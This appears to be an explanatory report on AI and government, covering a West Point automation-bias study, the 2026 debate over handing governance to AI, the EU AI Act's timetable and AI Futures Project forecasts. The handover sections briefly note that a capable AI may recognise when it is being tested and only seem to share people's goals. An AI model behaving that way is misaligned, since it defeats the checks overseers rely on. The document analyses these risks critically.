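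People who are given a machine's advice may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or reject it even when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian plane, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

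To measure both tendencies, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. These people were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Some of these features were partly or fully hidden. After a first answer, participants usually received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

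The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, when the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

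The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes training with AI, may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that AI training explains it, because participants who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the public took it before chatbots were widely used.

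In the last row, both groups appear to reject good advice often, but the figure is probably far too high. Each round had nine possible versions, four of them with AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times. The published percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is nearly all of these, so they apparently include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

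Cadets also changed their answers more often after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) than from one described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real command post if the description were honest. In the experiment, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets gained nothing from trusting it more. A ministry that believes a supplier's sales claims could make the same mistake.

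### How a better adviser can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a ministry answers yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right with probability a. Its officials catch a share c of the wrong advice and mistakenly reject a share r of the right advice. The ministry then decides correctly with probability

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

| AI adviser and staff | AI is right | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice caught | Ministry is right |
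|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful staff | 90% | 2% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Newer model, staff accept everything | 94% | 0% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Newer model, careful staff | 94% | 2% | 60% | 95.7% |
| Newer model, distrustful staff | 94% | 20% | 60% | 78.8% |

The newer model makes 40% fewer errors than the older one, yet the ministry's decisions get slightly worse if staff stop checking its recommendations. There is some reason to expect them to stop, since an official who has read 500 good recommendations has little incentive to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

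More checking by officials can make decisions worse, because each rejection of good advice adds an error. Csaszar and colleagues described this "augmentation trap" for companies choosing ventures. If the AI is right 90% of the time and officials catch 60% of its mistakes, they improve on the AI alone only if they reject less than 6.7% of its good advice. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6%. But this calculation counts all errors equally. Officials who stop one mistaken air strike may be worth having even if they reject a lot of good advice about routine purchases.

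A ministry can test how well its staff check advice by occasionally giving them advice it knows to be wrong. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto scanner screens. The results would show how the officials and the model perform together, and only their combined judgement can be compared with the ministry's judgement before it used the model.

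### The case for handover, and the objection from self-government

If officials' checks came to add mostly errors, it would be natural to ask why officials should decide at all. From October to December 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about "handover", the deliberate transfer of governing decisions from people to AI.

Scott Alexander argues for handover in his essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats the state as a service provider, which people may automate if machines serve them better. He describes several versions of handover, and the fifth, titled "God", goes well beyond services. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with their goals, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

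The comparison with a service works well for Diella's original job, because nobody loses power they cared about when a machine issues a birth certificate faster than a clerk. It works fairly well for choosing the cheapest qualified bidder to build a hospital. It works less well for deciding whether the town should have a hospital or a new road, because residents want different things and there is no neutral standard for serving them better. Alexander's argument applies to that decision only if the AI can also settle whose wishes should prevail, or if people agree to let it decide.

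Teslo, a science writer, published her reply on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company had casually told her that permanent rule by a superintelligence was the only future he could see. He didn't prefer that future, but he feared human extinction more.

Her main objection is that people would live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how people would remain useful to one another. If the AI turned out to govern well, that would resolve only the question about benevolence. The other objections would remain, just as adults whose parents still chose their jobs and spouses would have a legitimate complaint even if the parents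 chose wisely.

Supporters of handover could fairly answer that voters already live under institutions they don't directly control, such as central banks and constitutional courts. But a legislature can change a central bank's mandate and a country can amend its constitution, while the handover Teslo describes is permanent. A reversible version would be easier to defend, but it would require enough people to keep the skills to run a government themselves.

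### The denials

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humans should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the same day that he wanted to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei called the idea absurd and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In his view, no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination.

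Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, he said, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His denial is therefore consistent with his prediction of a "country of geniuses", because it does not depend on doubts about what AI will be able to do.

He distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of the automation of whole tasks, though he would slow it where it threatens severe job losses or where AI builds new AI without enough supervision. The distinction is harder to draw in government, because evaluating a tender is both a whole task and a use of state power.

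The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because "some decision-making power" is much less than free will. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the accusation uncharitable and notes that his AI coding assistant already makes decisions for him. He also finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that Amodei supports handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is higher inside the companies. Even if that estimate is right, it does not show what Amodei intends.

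Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project to build AGI. He also mentions an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is awkward for Anthropic but weak evidence of a plan. The complaint about voting is more serious, because if legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as Amodei says, it should also matter in deciding whether to build AGI.

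Other industry leaders also rejected handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea" and that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against it. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they talk about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

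### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks that the people who deny planning it have no other plan. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks company leaders talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps the AI itself, will find an answer later.

He credits the computer scientist Boaz Barak with one of the better attempts. Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems closely and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. But Barak expects this to fail on the current path. Mowshowitz argues that it would require a cap on the speed of progress and Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

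Competition is one source of the instability. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that the organisations which bet on AI have done best and tend to hand more and more of themselves over to it. Suppose two rival defence ministries use AI to detect attacks. One requires an officer to approve every response, which takes ten minutes, and the other lets its AI respond in seconds. The first ministry may drop its rule out of fear, even if everyone there thinks the rule is right.

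Handover could therefore happen through many small decisions, without a vote or an announcement. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to receive reports on how much of this work AI companies have automated. Such reports would at least make a gradual handover visible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Ministers might then keep their legal powers but have no basis for rejecting a machine's recommendations.

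Mowshowitz's argument has a gap, because a stable alternative may exist even though nobody has found one yet. Nuclear powers have largely kept launch decisions with humans, although an automatic response would be faster. Competition also threatens his own preferred option, since if one company refuses to build superintelligence, a rival may build it. He could reply that a ban on building it is easier to enforce than a rule about who makes decisions. Inspectors can find the enormous data centre needed to train a frontier model, but they would struggle to tell whether a minister had thought about a recommendation or simply signed it.

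### Which steps depend on AI's ability

The case for handover combines a prediction about AI with several claims that better AI would not settle.

| Step in the argument | Does it require AI to judge better than institutions? | What would remain in dispute if AI did judge better? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines would serve citizens better | Yes | What counts as better service |
| People can confirm that the AI is aligned | No | Whether any test is good enough |
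| Better service justifies giving up control | No | How much self-government is worth |
| The public has agreed to the transfer | No | Who must agree, and whether they can reverse it |
| Competition leaves no alternative | Not necessarily | Whether rivals can agree on limits |

For the first step, there is little evidence about the hardest decisions. Wargame experiments with AI models have not shown that a government would be better off taking the models' advice, and Altman's prediction for 2028 is about capacity rather than judgement.

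Greater ability could make the second step harder. A more capable system is better at recognising when it is being tested, and its plans may be too complex for people to check. An AI that only seemed to share its citizens' goals would be more dangerous if it were excellent at governing than if it were mediocre, so accepting the first step gives more reason to worry about the second.

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree on the third step. Amodei and Teslo could grant that an AI would run hospitals, courts and the budget better than any cabinet, and still refuse to give it final authority. Alexander's argument from better service depends on that forecast, but accepting it would not commit him to handover now, because his "God" version applies only after people are satisfied that the AI is aligned.

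The last step depends least on how capable the AI is. A ministry under pressure from a faster rival, or short of money, might stop reviewing its AI's recommendations because review takes too long, even if those recommendations were no better than the ones officials used to make.

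## The speed of institutions: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the world's first comprehensive law on AI, and its timetable shows how much the technology can advance while legislators negotiate. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or controlling a border. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

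### From proposal to postponement

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, which suits software that reads X-rays or sorts job applications. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has no single purpose. National governments had already begun to discuss such systems, but ChatGPT's popularity made them a central issue. The final deal of December 2023 added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, with extra safety requirements for the most powerful ones. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

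Legislators then postponed some of those duties before they began. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the national governments failed to agree in April 2026 and reached a deal in May. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The law firm Steptoe notes that the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

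The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Rapid progress in AI was not the main reason, though another provision does respond to new technology. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

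The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the amendment took eight. So the EU can legislate fairly quickly, at least when much of the new law gives companies more time to comply.

### What AI could do at each date

In April 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but made elementary mistakes. By the December 2023 deal, GPT-4 could answer hard questions about law and science. The table adds each model's 50% time horizon from METR, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Where no new model came out on a given date, the table uses one released shortly before or after.

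| Date | Step in the law | Leading AI and its time horizon | Doublings since April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, about 9 seconds | 0 |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | ChatGPT, about 30 seconds | about 2 |
| December 2023 | Legislators agree on the text | GPT-4, 3.5 minutes | about 4.5 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 to 20 minutes | 6 to 7 |
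| February 2025 | First bans apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | about 8.5 |
| August 2025 | General-purpose duties apply | GPT-5, 3.6 hours | about 10.5 |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, most high-risk duties do not | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | at least 12.5 |
| December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes applies | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | about 14 |

The last reading comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. This reading is less reliable than METR's own figures.

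Between the proposal and the original date for the high-risk duties, the time horizon doubled at least 12 times. It grew from 9 seconds to 16 hours, a factor of 6,400, or almost four orders of magnitude. At METR's long-run average of one doubling every 196 days, it would have doubled just under ten times in that period. If it keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR found for models since 2023, it will grow about 13-fold during the 16-month postponement.

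Errors in METR's human timings matter less here than elsewhere, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the number of doublings unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that such errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

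Some doublings also represent much less progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. About four of the doublings in the table fall in that range, so the models may not have needed to improve much for those.

AI clearly outpaced the EU on this measure, but a law can remain useful without changing as fast as AI does. A ban on social scoring applies whether a model's time horizon is nine seconds or nine months. The original draft became outdated because a new kind of product did not fit its categories, and counting how often the time horizon doubled would not have revealed that problem.

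### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that such gaps will become far more serious. MacAskill is a philosopher, and both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation stays at roughly its present speed.

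Their argument starts from an estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort at least 25-fold. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold, which together give the factor of 25. They describe AI's growth as 600 times faster because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times 4%.

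They think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

To work out how much research a century of progress would need, they use a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ / A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For technology to immediately grow ten times faster, research effort must increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep technology growing that fast as ideas get harder to find, effort must then rise by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years. The total increase is about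 620-fold, far less than the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario.

If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. But institutions depend on people, who can't think or learn ten times faster, and many of their procedures have fixed schedules. During the covid pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the normal pace, the world would go through more than 32 years of ordinary technological change in the 39 months it took to pass the AI Act.

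The economic model assumes that AI can replace human researchers and that thinking is the main limit on progress, but many fields also need laboratories, clinical trials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computing and simulation could advance fast enough to raise the average. However, in a footnote, they consider a model in which additional researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year, only slightly above the 15% their argument requires. This figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

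### How institutions could keep up

Governments mostly have to deal with the AI that people use, and use spreads more slowly than capability grows. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, on the grounds that companies and hospitals need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. An employer, for example, is unlikely to hand over all its hiring decisions as soon as a model sets a benchmark record. There is also some evidence of a gap between test scores and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

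This lag offers little protection against misuse. A person who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't have to reorganise anything. The EU's amendment describes an "urgent need" for a ban because apps that make such pictures had already spread.

Institutions can also use AI to work faster. Suppose analysis and drafting took a third of the 39 months needed to pass the AI Act, and AI made that part ten times faster. Those 13 months would shrink to 1.3, but the whole process would still take about 27 months because negotiations and votes would take as long as before. Officials prone to automation bias might also make mistakes faster when drafting with AI. Still, technical standards held up the high-risk duties, and AI could plausibly help people write those standards sooner.

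MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by changing the rules on buying AI models and by training staff. When they wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive fields could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

Legislators can also write laws that officials may update. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, it could have grown 12-fold between the political deal on the Act in December 2023 and August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

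According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start once it had confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators may need to amend the Act again.

### The reported pause in cryptography research

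Some institutions can act without passing a law. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA made the request weeks before the story and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

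VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the matter to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked for a pause, and it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 8 December Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed accounts of such a request.

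Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which does not share these weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

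The government was much faster here than the EU was with the AI Act, though it still took months to get from the first private talks to the NSA's public warning on 2 December. The agency had its own experts and only a few companies to deal with, and it did not need a vote. But a request is weaker than a law, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a pause would have been wise. VandeHei reports that the NSA also reviews unreleased models and sometimes delays them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

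### Slow decisions and bad decisions

Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, argues that lawmakers cannot oversee a technology they barely understand. In 2018 an American senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free service, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it ran advertisements. Rusbridger's examples show ignorance rather than slowness, and voting sooner would not help senators regulate a company they don't understand.

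Delay can improve a decision if people use the time to find mistakes. NIST, the American standards agency, opened a public competition for post-quantum encryption in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. In 2022 researchers broke two of the candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, using ordinary computers. A faster process might have put one of them into banks and phones. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found do not affect NIST's standards. The NSA could therefore recommend a replacement at once in 2026, partly because NIST had taken eight years to choose it.

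Delay helped the AI Act in a similar way. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft in 2022, the law would have had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to reopen it soon after ChatGPT appeared. The later postponement is harder to assess. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, it should give companies the standards and guidelines they need before the high-risk duties begin. Until then, job applicants whom an AI system rejects unfairly lack the protection those duties would provide. Cuatrecasas also points to an exemption for systems already in use by the new date, which have to comply fully only if their design changes significantly. A longer delay therefore lets more systems qualify.

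It is too early to tell whether the EU judged well, because most of the high-risk duties have not started. Researchers could test this by comparing how often hiring systems unfairly reject applicants before and after December 2027, ideally alongside the same figures from similar countries that have no such law. They would also need to allow for changes in the AI, since employers may by then use very different systems from those the Commission had in mind in 2021.

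## The AI Futures Project: dating superintelligence by extrapolation

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of December 2027, the month the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start. It publishes the model behind its forecasts, so readers can change an assumption and see how much the dates shift.

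### The "AI 2027" scenario

The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain and gives numbers for the progress of its AI. In this scenario, coding is fully automated by early 2027, and AI then speeds up AI research so much that an "intelligence explosion" follows later that year.

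Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, summarises the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The American government draws the AI companies closer, China steals the leading model, and both countries neglect safety to stay ahead. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and Alexander described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

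### Four milestones

The project's later forecasts use four milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
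| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The project also defines "much better", which few forecasters attempt. A superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

In a game where the best player is rated 400 Elo points above the median professional, the best player is favored ten to one against that professional. Under this definition, a superintelligence would be rated another 800 points higher and favored a hundred to one against the best player. If the best player led by only 100 points, the superintelligence would be favored about three to one. The definition therefore does not require a lead of orders of magnitude.

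In some fields, no system could meet the definition. Suppose that chance prevents even a perfect forecaster from getting a Brier score below 0.09 in a tournament, and that the median professional scores 0.12 and the best 0.10. A superintelligence would need to score 0.06, which is impossible. The definition also requires a scale on which gaps can be compared, and no such scale exists for foreign ministers.

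### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the model behind the scenario and forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Its main variable is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for software improvements. AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows, so the forecaster has to estimate how much an Automated Coder needs.

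At first the project used only METR's time horizon for this. That method requires guessing how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company would give up its engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon's growth will speed up. In one version of the model, changing that assumption alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

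In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster an AI company's software engineers work with AI than without it. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder, then work out when revenue would reach that level. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

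Each author runs the model with each method and combines the results. The authors give uplift the most weight, and they think the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than its time horizon or the revenue it would bring in.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because one person chose the settings for all three methods and they share the same assumptions about how effective compute grows. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views.

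### The uplift calculation

The authors also published a simple version that anyone can check. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every T months, the time left is

months = T × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

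| Assumption changed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 8.5 | May 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Doubling time of 12 months | 51 | November 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift needed of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

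The required uplift has little effect on the forecast date, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The doubling time has a much larger effect, but the evidence for it is poor. In surveys of Anthropic employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the change in method could explain part of the rise.

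The authors lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. That figure comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

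### How automated research feeds back

The full model goes beyond the simple version by simulating a feedback loop. AI that writes code faster lets a company run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power. Successful experiments improve the software, which makes the next AI more capable and speeds up the following round. An August update added the time needed to train a new AI system before it can use the improvements, which made very fast progress less likely in the simulation.

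Once AI can do all the coding, humans mainly contribute research taste. In the model, top researchers get about four times as much progress as median researchers from the same experiments. Kokotajlo assumes that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's taste by three standard deviations, as measured among human researchers. At that pace, an AI with a median researcher's taste would reach the level of a top researcher in about a year. Lifland assumes 2.3 standard deviations, which would make it about 16 months.

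With Lifland's settings in an earlier version of the model, better taste alone kept progress accelerating in only 38% of simulations, and the median simulation took five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was 18 months. In August, Lifland said he expects a faster rise than the model projects because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

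### How the dates have moved

In August the three authors published these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Chance of arrival by then | Kokotajlo | Brendan Halstead | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than his result from the simple version, mainly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI takes over more of the work. Lifland added time for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had also given a later date than the AI 2027 model, which predicted a slightly more demanding coding milestone for December 2028. He said 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth.

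If we add each man's earlier estimate of the remaining time to his August median, superintelligence arrives around spring 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. These dates are rough because adding two medians does not give the exact median of the total, and both men have since changed their views on the later stages.

The forecast dates moved first later, then earlier. By August 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2029. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 when the new model came out, mid-2028 in April 2026 and November 2027 in August 2026. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

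All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits or voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption explicitly only in August, after finding that its authors had not been clear about what they were forecasting. If governments slowed AI development in 2027 and the milestones came late, the forecasts would not have been wrong.

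### Grading the scenario

The project also checks its scenario against events. If a measure has made only three-quarters of the gain that AI 2027 predicted by a given date, progress on that measure is at 75% of the predicted pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the overall pace at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

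The AI Futures Project calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Among the measures, its largest error was on public attention to AI, which grew less than it had predicted, according to the survey it had chosen. Its account of China in mid-2026 was also mostly wrong, because the government had not visibly merged the country's AI projects into one.

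This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but the graded period ends before most of the events that make the scenario alarming. A forecaster who is right about benchmark scores in 2026 could still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research.

### The November revision

In an update on 10 November, all six authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, Lifland had given only a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by June 2027.

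*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's study of Anthropic as the main reason. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, as METR guessed, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the pace in AI 2027 would have reached this figure around April 2027, five months later.

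Reality could be behind the scenario in August and ahead of it in November because the August grade combines many measures, while the November comparison uses only the speed-up from AI, which drives everything later in the scenario. The November figure also depends on METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the overall speed-up. If AI accounted for only half, the figure would be 1.45.

The update used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

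| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 |

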